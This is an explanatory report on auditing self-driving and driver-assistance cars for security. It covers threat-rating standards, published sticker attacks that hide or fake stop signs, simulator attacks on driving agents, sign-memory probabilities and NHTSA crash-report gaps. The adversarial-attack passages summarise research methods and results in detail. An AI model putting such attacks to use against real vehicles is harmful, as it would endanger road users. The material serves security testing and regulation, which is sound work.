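Carmakers decide which threats deserve attention using ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Analysts list what an attacker could damage, trace the possible routes to it, and rate how hard each route would be and how much harm would result. In one common scheme, they rate difficulty by the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the system and equipment an attacker would need, and by the opportunity to reach the system.

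None of these scores is based on a count of past attacks, so analysts can rate an attack that has no history, but they have no record against which to correct a bad rating. For the sticker on the stop sign, the equipment is cheap and the sign stands in public day and night, so the attack is easy in terms of equipment and access. It looks hard overall if designing the sticker requires the model's weights and a specialist, but it needs no expertise if a working design is already in circulation. Two competent analysts could therefore put the same sticker at opposite ends of the scale, and with no recorded attacks neither could show that the other was wrong.

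Ma, in *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*, argues that the method suits driving software poorly for another reason. Ma is a security engineer at the self-driving company PlusAI, and the piece is an opinion post on the company's blog that presents no data. Ma says analysts usually work from architecture diagrams, while the openings an attacker could use lie two or three levels of detail further down. The analysis looks complete because it covers everything in the documents. Ma mainly has ordinary software in mind, such as internal connections that accept messages without checking who sent them, but the argument applies at least as well to trained models. A diagram will show a box called "sign recognition" but not how the recogniser responds to a sticker.

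The legal counterpart of the standard is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which governs vehicle cybersecurity approval in the countries that apply it. (UNECE is the UN commission under which the vehicle forum meets.) A maker must assess the risks to each vehicle type, considering every threat on an official list as well as "any other relevant risk". The approval authority must refuse approval if the maker skipped a listed threat. The regulation does not prescribe a rating scale, and the maker categorises the risks using its own process. The authority then tests a sample of the protective measures, concentrating on the risks the maker rated high.

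A low rating can thus persist because it draws less scrutiny. If a maker rates altered signs as unlikely because nobody has recorded an attack with one, the authority will probably spend its time on something else, and the next assessment will start with no more evidence than the last. As a safeguard, UNECE lets the authority sample beyond the high risks. It also requires makers to keep the assessment current, monitor vehicles in use and report at least once a year on new attacks, but they can report only the attacks they detect.

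The official threat list does not mention trained models or training data. Most of its entries concern servers, wireless links, software updates, plug-in devices and encryption. Some attacks on trained models fit an existing entry anyway.

| Attack | Nearest entry on the UN list | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a model from a supplier | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Well |
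| Copying the model from a car | Extraction of proprietary software | Well |
| Corrupted training photographs | Unauthorised access to data on back-end servers | Poorly, if the photographs came from a public source |
| Altered road sign | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Loosely |

The list illustrates the last of these entries with a magnet held to a sensor on the gearbox. Altering a sign does not tamper with the sensor, because the camera still takes an accurate picture of the sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats "to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign touches none of these. Another entry mentions interference with sensors, but its countermeasure is to apply security controls to systems with remote access, which would not help against an altered sign. In such a case the maker has to find a measure that does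 help. The maker must also assess altered signs if they are a relevant risk, whether or not the list names them. But without a listed entry, the maker is the first to judge whether they are relevant, and an omission will stand unless the authority notices it and objects.

No change to this seems close. In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft clarifying which vehicles the regulation covers, and guidance on vehicles converted after approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), both are due for decision in March 2027, and the published excerpts from the session do not mention trained models. The working party's cybersecurity group is also looking at the new regulation on automated driving, whose cyber and software requirements were on its agenda in April, as GlobalAutoRegs noted. That regulation might be a more natural place to address trained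 models. Fernández Llorca and colleagues say that existing standards may not apply to AI components, although the analysis they cite examined ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and not ISO/SAE 21434.

### Hostile acts that need no clever attack

In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues could describe only one deliberate attack on a trained system in detail, and it involved none of the calculated changes that attackers make in academic research. A respondent reported that employees who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. It is unclear from the reply what the data was for, and it may have had nothing to do with cars. But driving models depend on the same kind of labelling, and the German trial audit would not necessarily have caught such sabotage. It required the training and test sets to be independent, and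 independent sets can still contain the same errors if the same people mislabel both in the same way.

On the street, attackers have even simpler options. Someone who wants to stop a robotaxi can put a traffic cone on its bonnet or smash a sensor. A group could book dozens of cars to one street and never get in. None of this requires any knowledge of the models, and it costs almost nothing, so by the usual reasoning about costs, an operator should worry about these acts before a carefully designed sticker.

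A security test of the recogniser would miss all three. If the car detects the cone on its bonnet and stops, every label is correct and adversarial accuracy is unchanged, but the attacker has still stopped the car by exploiting its cautious design. Ma describes the same weakness in safety monitors, which bring a car to a controlled stop when something looks wrong. Anyone who knows which conditions trigger the stop can create them without any software failing.

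Safety engineers already plan for parts that break, so a smashed sensor is closer to what they test. According to Ma, however, they assume that faults are random. Suppose each of two cameras fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 100 million, which the maker may reasonably call negligible. But a vandal who breaks one camera will probably break the other too, so that estimate doesn't apply to vandalism.

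An attacker can make false bookings without tampering with the car. Each car drives correctly to a real address, and the harm comes from how many arrive. The UN list includes attacks that stop a company's servers from working, but during this attack the servers work normally. An examiner who approves one type of vehicle has no obvious reason to ask what happens when fifty of them drive into the same dead-end street.

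A vehicle test would cover the cone only if somebody had thought to include it in the test plan. A process review or a safety-case check has a better chance of covering it, because the examiner can start from the outcome and does not have to predict the attacker. The examiner can ask what happens if a car stops where it must not, and how quickly the company can move it. The maker needs an answer whether the cause is a cone, a vandal or a software fault.

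### The argument for testing the worst attacker

Worst-case testing is another way to avoid predicting the attacker, because if the strongest possible attack fails, every weaker one will fail too. Fernández Llorca and colleagues base their case for white-box audits on this argument.

The argument works well for some parts of the threat model. The auditor does not have to guess what attackers know, because the audit assumes that they know everything. The auditor also does not have to guess which wrong label attackers want, because a recogniser that no permitted change can push to any wrong label is safe whichever one they choose. Trained models in particular call for caution because every car of one type may run the same model, so an attack that works on one could work on all of them. A single leak can also make a difficult attack easy overnight, and the absence of earlier attacks would then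 be weak evidence of safety.

What the argument cannot remove is the guess about capabilities. Let $R$ be the set of changes that real attackers will make, and $S$ the set that the auditor allows. If $S$ contains everything in $R$, then

$$A_{\text{adv}}(S) \le A_{\text{adv}}(R)$$

and the true worst-case score is a safe underestimate of the accuracy on the road. If attackers do something outside $S$, the inequality can fail. A very large $S$ would be safe but useless, since every recogniser fails if the attacker may paint over the sign. Without an agreed limit for cars, the auditor is guessing about the attacker again, only under another name.

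The search is the other weak point. Formal verification can prove that no harmful change exists within a limit, but Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention it only for small critical applications. For a real recogniser the auditor normally has just the measured score $\hat{A}(S)$ from an incomplete search, which is an upper bound on the true one:

$$A_{\text{adv}}(S) \le \hat{A}(S)$$

Together, the two inequalities do not determine whether the measured score is higher or lower than the accuracy under real attacks. For example, the true worst-case accuracy might be 30%, the accuracy under real attacks 50% and the measured score 60%. The audit would then have overstated the recogniser's performance on the road, even though the auditor set out to assume the worst.

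Protection against the worst case can also have a price. Suppose that a maker has two recognisers. The first gets 1% of ordinary signs wrong and 60% of altered ones. The second, which the maker has hardened against attacks, gets 1.5% of ordinary signs wrong and 20% of altered ones. If $p$ is the share of signs that somebody has altered, the second makes fewer mistakes when

$$0.015(1-p) + 0.20p < 0.010(1-p) + 0.60p$$

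which works out to $p > 1/81$. A hostile sticker on one sign in 81 would be an extraordinary amount of sabotage, so on this count the maker should keep the first recogniser. But attackers choose signs where a mistake does the most damage. If a mistake on an altered sign is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even point drops to about one sign in 8,000, and the choice is much less obvious. The numbers are invented, but any real decision would have the same structure. It needs an estimate of how often people attack and how much harm they do, which worst-case testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

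White-box tests are still worth running, because a maker can fix a weakness more cheaply before sale than after an attack. But a single worst-case score is a poor basis for approving or refusing a car. A more useful audit would report accuracy at several attack limits, along with the easiest attack that succeeded and what it required. An authority can act on a finding that an attack needed only a printed sticker and an afternoon's work, with no access to the model. If the only successful attack needed the weights, a specialist and control over every pixel, the authority might reasonably ask the maker to protect the weights, and then focus on the traffic cones.

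## Why fooling one component need not fool the vehicle

Adversarial accuracy measures how well a recogniser labels single images. A car approaching a stop sign takes dozens of images, and its software combines them with data from other sensors, perhaps a map, and some ordinary rules before it brakes. This processing may correct an error in one image or amplify it. To judge what a failed component test means for road users, an auditor has to trace the error through the rest of the car.

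### From the camera to the brakes

In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, two specialists separately drew a graph of how the error would spread from the sensor to a physical effect, then resolved their disagreements. The graphs record expert judgement, not measurements, and cover only systems with separate modules, not end-to-end driving models.

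If something makes the camera miss a parked lorry, the car's lidar may still detect it. Many cars combine the detections from cameras, lidar and radar in a step called sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against a system with fusion. It remains unclear whether the errors caused by the other 55 would get past this step. Fusion probably helps less with a stop sign, since lidar is poorly suited to reading lettering, but a map that lists the sign could supply the missing information.

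The next component, the tracker, links the detections in successive images and keeps a record of each object. It tolerates a few missed detections, so an attack that hides an object has to work in nearly every image. But tracking can also amplify an error, because an object that appears in only some images can become a continuous track. In a demonstration on recorded traffic, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of one nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker opened a new record for the motorcycle and dropped the old one. The new record was too short for the prediction module to use, so the system briefly had no forecast for the car.

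Prediction can make a detection error more urgent. If the system detects a distant vehicle that isn't there and predicts that it will cross the car's path, the planner may brake hard at once. Prediction can also remove errors. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, makes no forecast for an object that is not moving fast enough, so an attack that distorts the forecast for a parked car would have no effect there, even if it works well against the forecasting model alone.

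Whether the car then does anything dangerous depends on the situation. A false obstacle just ahead will make almost any planner brake, whereas a missed stop sign causes a crash only if somebody is crossing. Errors in the car's estimate of its own position affect more of the system, because several modules use that estimate. When Zhang and colleagues shifted it by less than a metre, the prediction module wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. They worked from recordings, however, so no car braked in response.

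### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on cars that people can buy, and presented *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular US brands and agreed not to reveal which result belonged to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to test.

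The team chose the three published attacks that seemed most likely to work on a commercial car. All three use stickers to keep a recogniser from detecting a sign. The team could not inspect the cars' software, so they prepared each attack on two publicly available models and hoped it would also work on the cars. They tested five functions, running each of the 30 combinations of attack, model and function three times. They drove at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

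| Attack | Success against other research models, as first reported | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, both in all three runs, and the other 28 had no effect in any run. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the car that reads both kinds of sign. RP2 had the weakest published scores, but one of its two versions reached 100% against that function. FTE had the strongest scores and failed every time, even though its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car. The published scores therefore poorly predicted both how often the attacks would work and which would work best.

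Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three runs about 5% of the time. The 84 failed runs together are much better evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes all sales of five brands, although they tested cars from only four. It also assumes that every model of a brand behaves like the one tested. It is therefore safer to treat the study as evidence about four cars.

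The study examines what appears on the dashboard. Even the two successful attacks do not show that a car would have driven through a junction, because a driver may see the sign and stop.

### How a remembered sign changes the odds

Looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues found that some of the cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run. Ordinary tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds. These cars appear to store the sign's type and location and to clear the entry only after passing that spot.

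This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. To hide a sign, an attacker must prevent detection at every moment when the car could store it. A false sign has to register only once. Let $p$ be the chance that the attack succeeds at any one moment, and $n$ the number of such moments during the approach. Then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n \qquad\qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

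| Moments | Hiding a sign, $p = 0.9$ | Creating a false sign, $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

If a recogniser checks for a sign at 20 independent moments during an approach, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it throughout only about 12% of approaches. A false sign that the recogniser rejects 90% of the time at each moment is still accepted at least once on about 88% of approaches.

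Both formulas assume that the outcome at each moment is independent of the others. That is probably not quite true, because the car sees the same sticker in the same light throughout the approach. If the outcome were the same at every moment, the chances would stay at 90% and 10% however many moments there were. The real figures probably lie between these and those in the table.

Wang and colleagues use a more detailed version. They divide the approach into $k$ distance bands and measure the success rate per image in each band, $h_i$ for hiding and $a_i$ for a false sign. If $d$ is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, $v$ its speed and $t$ the time it needs to store a detection, then

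$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} h_i^{\,d/(kvt)} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-a_i)^{\,d/(kvt)}$$

SysHA is the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach, and SysAA is the chance that a false sign registers. Their formulas let the success rate vary with distance. If the rate is the same in every band, they reduce to the simpler formulas with $n = d/(vt)$. Both versions multiply probabilities, so they rest on the same independence assumption.

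For normal driving, Wang and colleagues assume two to five moments, because a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds and one second was enough for the cars to store it. They tried no shorter display, so the true storage time may be shorter, and their calculations average over storage times from 0.05 seconds to one second. A car at 30 mph covers the last 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, which gives 20 moments if storage takes about 0.11 seconds. The example with $n = 20$ is therefore within the range they considered, but nobody has measured it.

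The formulas also suggest that the low speed of the car-park tests may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If storage takes one second, an attacker with $p = 0.9$ would hide the sign on about 10% of approaches at the lower speed and 66% at the higher one.

To see how much the memory could matter, Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the three attacks against research models, this time giving the attacker white-box access.

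| Attack | Average success per image | Estimated success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE shows why an average can mislead. It hid the sign in 88.9% of images taken within five metres but in only 3.1% of those taken at 15 to 20 metres, where the car would have had plenty of chances to detect and store the sign.

False signs gave the opposite result. A published version of SIB that creates a false stop sign had a lower success rate per image than the hiding version. With memory included, however, its estimated success was 87.6% under white-box access, compared with 45.1% for hiding. Against models the attacker could not inspect, the estimates were 64.2% and 12.4%. Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the four cars, so this part of the argument still needs a road test.

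Memory also doesn't explain the car-park results by itself. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor. Another possibility is that the cars' recognisers differ too much from the models the team used to prepare the stickers.

The sticker that changes "stop" to "end of speed limit" is a different case, because the car detects a sign but stores the wrong type. The most distant view matters most if the car keeps the first label it stores, but the nearest view may determine the label if later ones replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues left this for later work, but a maker could tell an auditor which rule its software follows.

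### Attacks on whole driving systems

Researchers mostly use simulators to test whether an error reaches the steering or the brakes. In CARLA, an open-source simulator, a driving agent (the complete software that drives the simulated car) receives camera images and returns commands. Each command affects the next images the agent receives, which makes this a closed-loop test.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed printed patterns in the path of three agents from a public driving competition. They assumed the attacker knew the weights of each agent's model but could not alter its other sensors or code. Patterns meant to stop the car worked against all three agents. Patterns meant to steer it off course fooled the models in two agents, NEAT and TCP, but both cars stayed on course.

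Ordinary software explained why the steering attack failed. Both agents, TCP and NEAT, compare the model's proposed path with the next point on a satellite-navigation route, and follow the route if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the attack worked on TCP but still failed on NEAT, probably because of the controller that turns NEAT's proposed path into steering commands. The rule did not protect against sudden stops, perhaps because stopping does not conflict with the route. The study covered two locations in one simulated town, and the team turned off lighting effects on the patterns, which made the attack easier.

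Two other end-to-end agents did much worse. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the agents' camera images on a 1,130-metre route but left the lidar and other sensors alone. Driving scores fell by up to 99%, and even intermittent disturbances caused severe failures. A system with a second kind of sensor therefore won't necessarily use it to correct the first.

The driving score alone does not distinguish a crash from a standstill. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that commits each of these violations once but finishes the route scores 42. A car that stops for good after 11 metres, without hitting anything, scores about 1. A fall of 99% therefore shows that the agent stopped driving properly, but not whether it crashed.

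How long an error lasts can matter more than how convincing it is. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) gave simulated pedestrians T-shirts with a pattern that a model could mistake for a stop sign. They ran each version ten times against one agent. A single pedestrian never stopped the car, although the agent reported more stop signs than pedestrians. Two pedestrians standing still never stopped it either. Two who walked alongside the car, and so stayed in view longer, stopped it in five of the ten runs.

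In the control runs, walking pairs also stopped the car three times when they wore the ordinary picture from which the team had made the pattern, and once when they wore plain shirts. With ten runs each, the difference between five stops with the pattern and one with plain shirts could easily be chance. The evidence that movement made a difference is much stronger. Across all seven versions of the clothing, walking pairs stopped the car in 19 of 70 runs, while standing pairs never did.

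When Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked for an agent to attack, only one of the 27 available reliably stopped for a stop sign and drove on when there was none. An agent that ignores stop signs would pass any test in which an attacker tries to hide them, so an audit of the whole vehicle has to first check that the car obeys an unaltered sign.

Small robots allow attacks to be tested physically and cheaply. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran ten trials of each attack on a wheeled robot that followed a track at one to two metres per second. They measured how far each attack moved the steering command from normal, on the robot's own scale. False lane lines projected onto the floor moved it by 0.27, and tampering with the model's output on its way to the motors moved it by 0.72. Delaying the camera images cut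 the frame rate by about 75% but moved the steering command by less than 0.1.

Testing the model alone would not reveal the tampering, because the model's output was correct. But the robot had one camera, no sensor fusion and a simple controller that turned the model's output directly into steering. Little in this setup could compensate for an error, so the figures are weak evidence about road cars.

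### Testing the parts first or the whole first

A failed component test can overstate the danger. RP2 hid the sign from a research model in more than half of all images, but its estimated success rate against a system that remembers signs was below 7%. NEAT and TCP would also have failed a test of the model alone under the steering attacks, although neither simulated car left its lane.

A passed component test can understate the danger. Suppose an auditor requires a recogniser to reject false signs in more than 90% of images, the same threshold that the German trial audit used for rain. A recogniser that rejects 91% would pass. But if the vehicle checks for a sign at 20 independent moments during each approach and remembers any sign it detects, it would still register a false sign on about 85% of approaches.

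By testing components separately, an auditor can run thousands of images through a recogniser in an afternoon, use white-box access to search for weaknesses, and tell the maker which model failed. It is harder to decide which failures matter. Average accuracy is of little use, because an attack that hides a sign is limited by the distance at which it works worst, while an attack that creates one depends on the distance at which it works best. Accuracy for each distance band would be more informative, but the auditor would still need to know how the car stores the signs it detects.

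Testing the whole vehicle first answers the question an approval authority cares about, and it covers the memory, fusion and rules even if the auditor doesn't know about them. But each run is slow. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, and the light would have changed if they had done more runs. If the car passes, the auditor also can't tell which part of the system stopped the attack, which is the usual problem with black-box tests.

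Closed-loop runs are also harder to score than labels. A car never drives exactly the same way twice, and a small early deviation can grow into a large one later. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that combine vision and language, handles this by subtracting the deviation already present in an undisturbed run. An attack succeeds only if the average excess stays above a set threshold over a continuous stretch of the drive:

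$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W}\left(D_t^{\text{attack}} - D_t^{\text{normal}}\right) > \tau \quad \text{for some stretch } W \text{ of at least } w \text{ steps}$$

Here $D_t$ is the deviation at step $t$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. This keeps a momentary wobble from counting as a success and a serious swerve from being averaged out over a long, uneventful drive. The auditor still has to choose $w$ and $\tau$, preferably based on what would endanger someone. For example, half a second of unnecessary braking may be harmless on an empty street but dangerous on a motorway.

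An auditor would do better to start by testing the whole system without an attacker, replacing a component's output with a wrong one and observing what the car does. Wong and colleagues did this by forcing the model's proposed direction in NEAT and TCP to a constant left turn. Both cars stayed in their lane when the route rule was active, but not when it was switched off. For a sign recogniser with 43 labels, an auditor could try every wrong label in a simulator, each for different lengths of time, to see which ones lead to a dangerous manoeuvre.

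The auditor can then test the recogniser only for the errors that matter, and finish with a few runs of the complete car to check the simulator's results. If no wrong label causes harm in any tested situation, the size of the sticker matters much less. The method requires the maker's cooperation and a point where the auditor can replace the recogniser's output. End-to-end models offer few such points, so the auditor would have to rely more on attacking the whole system. Any change to the tracker, the sign memory or the route rule would also require new tests, even if the recogniser stayed the same.

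## What incident records contain and leave out

Records of real incidents could show what tests don't, such as which errors lead to crashes and whether anyone puts stickers on stop signs to fool driving systems. In the US, carmakers and robotaxi companies file thousands of crash reports a year with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes much of their content. But the public files leave out some details, and some events are never reported.

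### From the junction to the public file

Suppose a car with driver assistance approaches a stop sign with a sticker on it. The recogniser misclassifies the sign as "end of speed limit", the car drives on, and another car hits it from the side.

Many cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. It can show that the car did not slow down, but not which label the recogniser produced. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, note that even the recorders that Europe requires in cars with higher levels of automation lack detailed information about location, trajectory, time and context. An investigator needs the driving software's logs to find the wrong label, and the camera image to find the sticker.

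NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies its crash data, warns that many driver assistance systems record little about a crash and vary widely in their ability to send data to the maker. Most cars with these systems belong to private owners, so the maker may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. A robotaxi operator is better informed because it runs the cars itself, and they usually have more sensors and better data links.

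Once the maker knows of a reportable crash, it must tell NHTSA. It must also send an update if it receives new information, but it has no duty to look for any. A maker that never opens the camera images can therefore meet its obligations by reporting that the car entered the junction without stopping.

| Stage | What may survive of the stop-sign crash | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed and braking | The label and the camera image |
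| Data that reaches the maker | Whether the system was on, perhaps the label and image | Everything, if the car sends nothing and the owner stays silent |
| Report to NHTSA | Place, time, speed, injuries and a written account | The cause, if nobody looked for it |
| Public file | City, month, type of road, speed and severity | The day of the crash, and any details the maker claims are confidential |

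If no other car had been crossing the junction, the recogniser would have made the same mistake and the car would have driven through, but there would be no public record of it.

### What the US order requires

The reports come from an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and has amended three times. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It requires reports only from the companies it names, not from car owners. In May 2026 it named 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators, parts suppliers and chipmakers.

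A crash falls under the order if it happened on a public road in the US and the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A maker therefore cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the system handed control back a second before impact. A crash also counts if the car touched nothing but its steering or braking allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. The maker has to report a crash even if it learned of it from a news story or a lawsuit and disputes what happened.

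The deadline depends on the severity of the crash and the kind of system.

| Most serious outcome | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
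| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, after another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| A near miss | No report | No report |

Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 amendment reduced the order's reporting burden. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for the worst crashes, stopped requiring driver assistance reports for tow-aways alone, and introduced the $1,000 threshold. Companies no longer have to file a monthly statement when they have nothing to report, or report a crash that another company has already reported unless they have different information. NHTSA expects reporting to take the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. In late 2024, Donald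 Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the order altogether, according to a Reuters report relayed by Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*.

In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years. Its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), responds to fourteen public comments, most of them supportive. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, for example, calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work. Some commenters wanted mileage figures, reports of near misses or independent checks of what companies submit. NHTSA declined all three and left the order unchanged, mainly because of the extra burden. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another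 chance to request these additions.

The thresholds suit NHTSA's purpose of spotting defects that deserve an investigation, but they suit a security auditor less well. If a robotaxi stops for no good reason and the driver behind bumps into it, causing $600 of damage and no injuries, the operator does not have to report it. NHTSA says it designed the thresholds to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary one. Most of those are probably the other driver's fault. But Wong and colleagues' attacks made all three of their simulated driving agents stop unnecessarily, so the thresholds also exclude some of the events in which such an attack might show up.

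### Two files and no mileage

NHTSA publishes automated driving and driver assistance crashes in separate files. It expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,704 for driver assistance, although millions of cars have driver assistance and far fewer drive themselves. The higher count does not mean that automated driving is more dangerous, because more kinds of crash must be reported for it. About 2,615 of its reports are monthly ones for minor crashes, which makers of driver assistance never have to report. The other 2,810 include crashes reported because a vehicle was towed away, a criterion that applies only to automated driving.

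A person supervising driver assistance may prevent a crash that the system was about to cause, or may cause one within 30 seconds of taking over. Incident records therefore show how the person and the system performed together, and are weak evidence of how the system would perform alone.

Comparing companies within one file is not much safer, because the order does not ask how many cars a company has or how far they drive. Let $\lambda$ be the number of reportable crashes per million miles, $M$ the distance driven in millions of miles, and $s$ the share of those crashes that the company learns about and reports. The expected number of reports is

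$$R = \lambda M s$$

A maker can file fewer crash reports than another even though its cars crash more often per mile. In a hypothetical example, one maker's cars drive 100 million miles with one crash per million. The maker learns of about 90% of these crashes through good data links, so it files 90 reports. A second maker's cars drive 50 million miles with three crashes per million, but the maker learns of only 20% of them, so it files 30.

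Mileage would solve only part of this problem. Dividing reports by miles gives $\lambda s$, which is 0.9 for the first maker and 0.6 for the second, so the more dangerous cars would still look safer. An auditor also needs an estimate of $s$, which the files don't contain. When Engadget reported that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes then on file, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, pointed out that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than its competitors and collects more crash data as events happen.

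Some companies publish distances themselves, but their figures are not necessarily comparable. Fortune (2026) cites over 127 million miles of autonomous driving by Waymo, the robotaxi company, and Tesla's own figure of one crash per 6.36 million miles with driver assistance on. Waymo's cars drove themselves, whereas a person was supposed to be watching the road in the Teslas.

Under earlier versions of the order, some companies also mislabelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them on corrections. When a company enters the type of system as "Unknown, see Narrative", NHTSA leaves the crash out of its charts, and readers can classify it only if the narrative is public.

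NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. Statistical methods can help determine how much to infer from the counts, but they cannot recover a cause that the public file omits.

### Tesla's redacted narratives

A company may claim three fields of an incident report as confidential business information: the narrative, which is the company's written account of what happened; the version of the driving system; and whether the car was within the limits the system was designed for. Without these fields, a reader cannot tell what the system did, whether it should have been running there, or whether a later version fixed the problem.

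A company marks the words in its narrative that it considers confidential and sends NHTSA a justification. NHTSA withholds those words until its chief counsel has decided on the claim, so a blacked-out narrative does not mean that NHTSA has agreed to keep it secret. The order requires such claims to be "narrowly tailored", which is hard to reconcile with redacting an entire narrative.

Tesla claimed confidentiality for nearly everything. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) counted nearly 4,000 Tesla driver assistance crashes in the files, about 85% of the industry's total, and found the narrative redacted in 99.9% of them, which would leave about four readable. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Lambert writes for the electric-car site Electrek, which has long criticised Tesla over this, but anyone can check the redactions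 in the public file.

Lambert's and NHTSA's totals are hard to reconcile. If 4,000 crashes are 85% of those on file, the whole industry has reported about 4,700 since 2021. NHTSA expects 3,704 driver assistance reports in a single year and says this matches what it has received under the new rules. Both figures can be right only if reports have risen steeply or Lambert and NHTSA are counting different things.

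According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" from disclosure because competitors could use the reports to judge its progress. Yet its robotaxi competitors Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility were already publishing detailed accounts, often several paragraphs long.

In May 2026 Tesla released the narratives of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported by then. The crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, each with a safety monitor in the car.

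| What the narrative describes | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the robotaxi while it was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
| The robotaxi hit a chain, trailer hitch, pole, kerb or parked truck | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the robotaxi into a fence or barricade | 2 |
| Other: a dog, a reversing car, and a kerb after a puncture | 3 |

Most of the accounts are mild, and many favour Tesla. The seven crashes in the first row are weak evidence against its software, and Electrek conceded that the redactions had made the record look worse than it was.

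The two crashes with a remote operator show how misleading the other fields can be. In both cases, the robotaxi was stuck and the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator then took over and drove it into an obstacle, once at 8 mph and once at 9. With the narrative redacted, each crash looked like an automated car hitting a fixed object. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* points out that remote staff at other companies usually advise the driving software rather than drive the car. Electrek (2026) reports that after a later crash in Houston, Tesla disclosed in a separate data field that a remote operator had been driving. Tesla does not disclose how often operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate.

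At least some newer robotaxi reports are readable too. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online incident registry, reproduces one from Dallas in September 2026. The report's standard fields list a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospital treatment. According to the narrative, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care.

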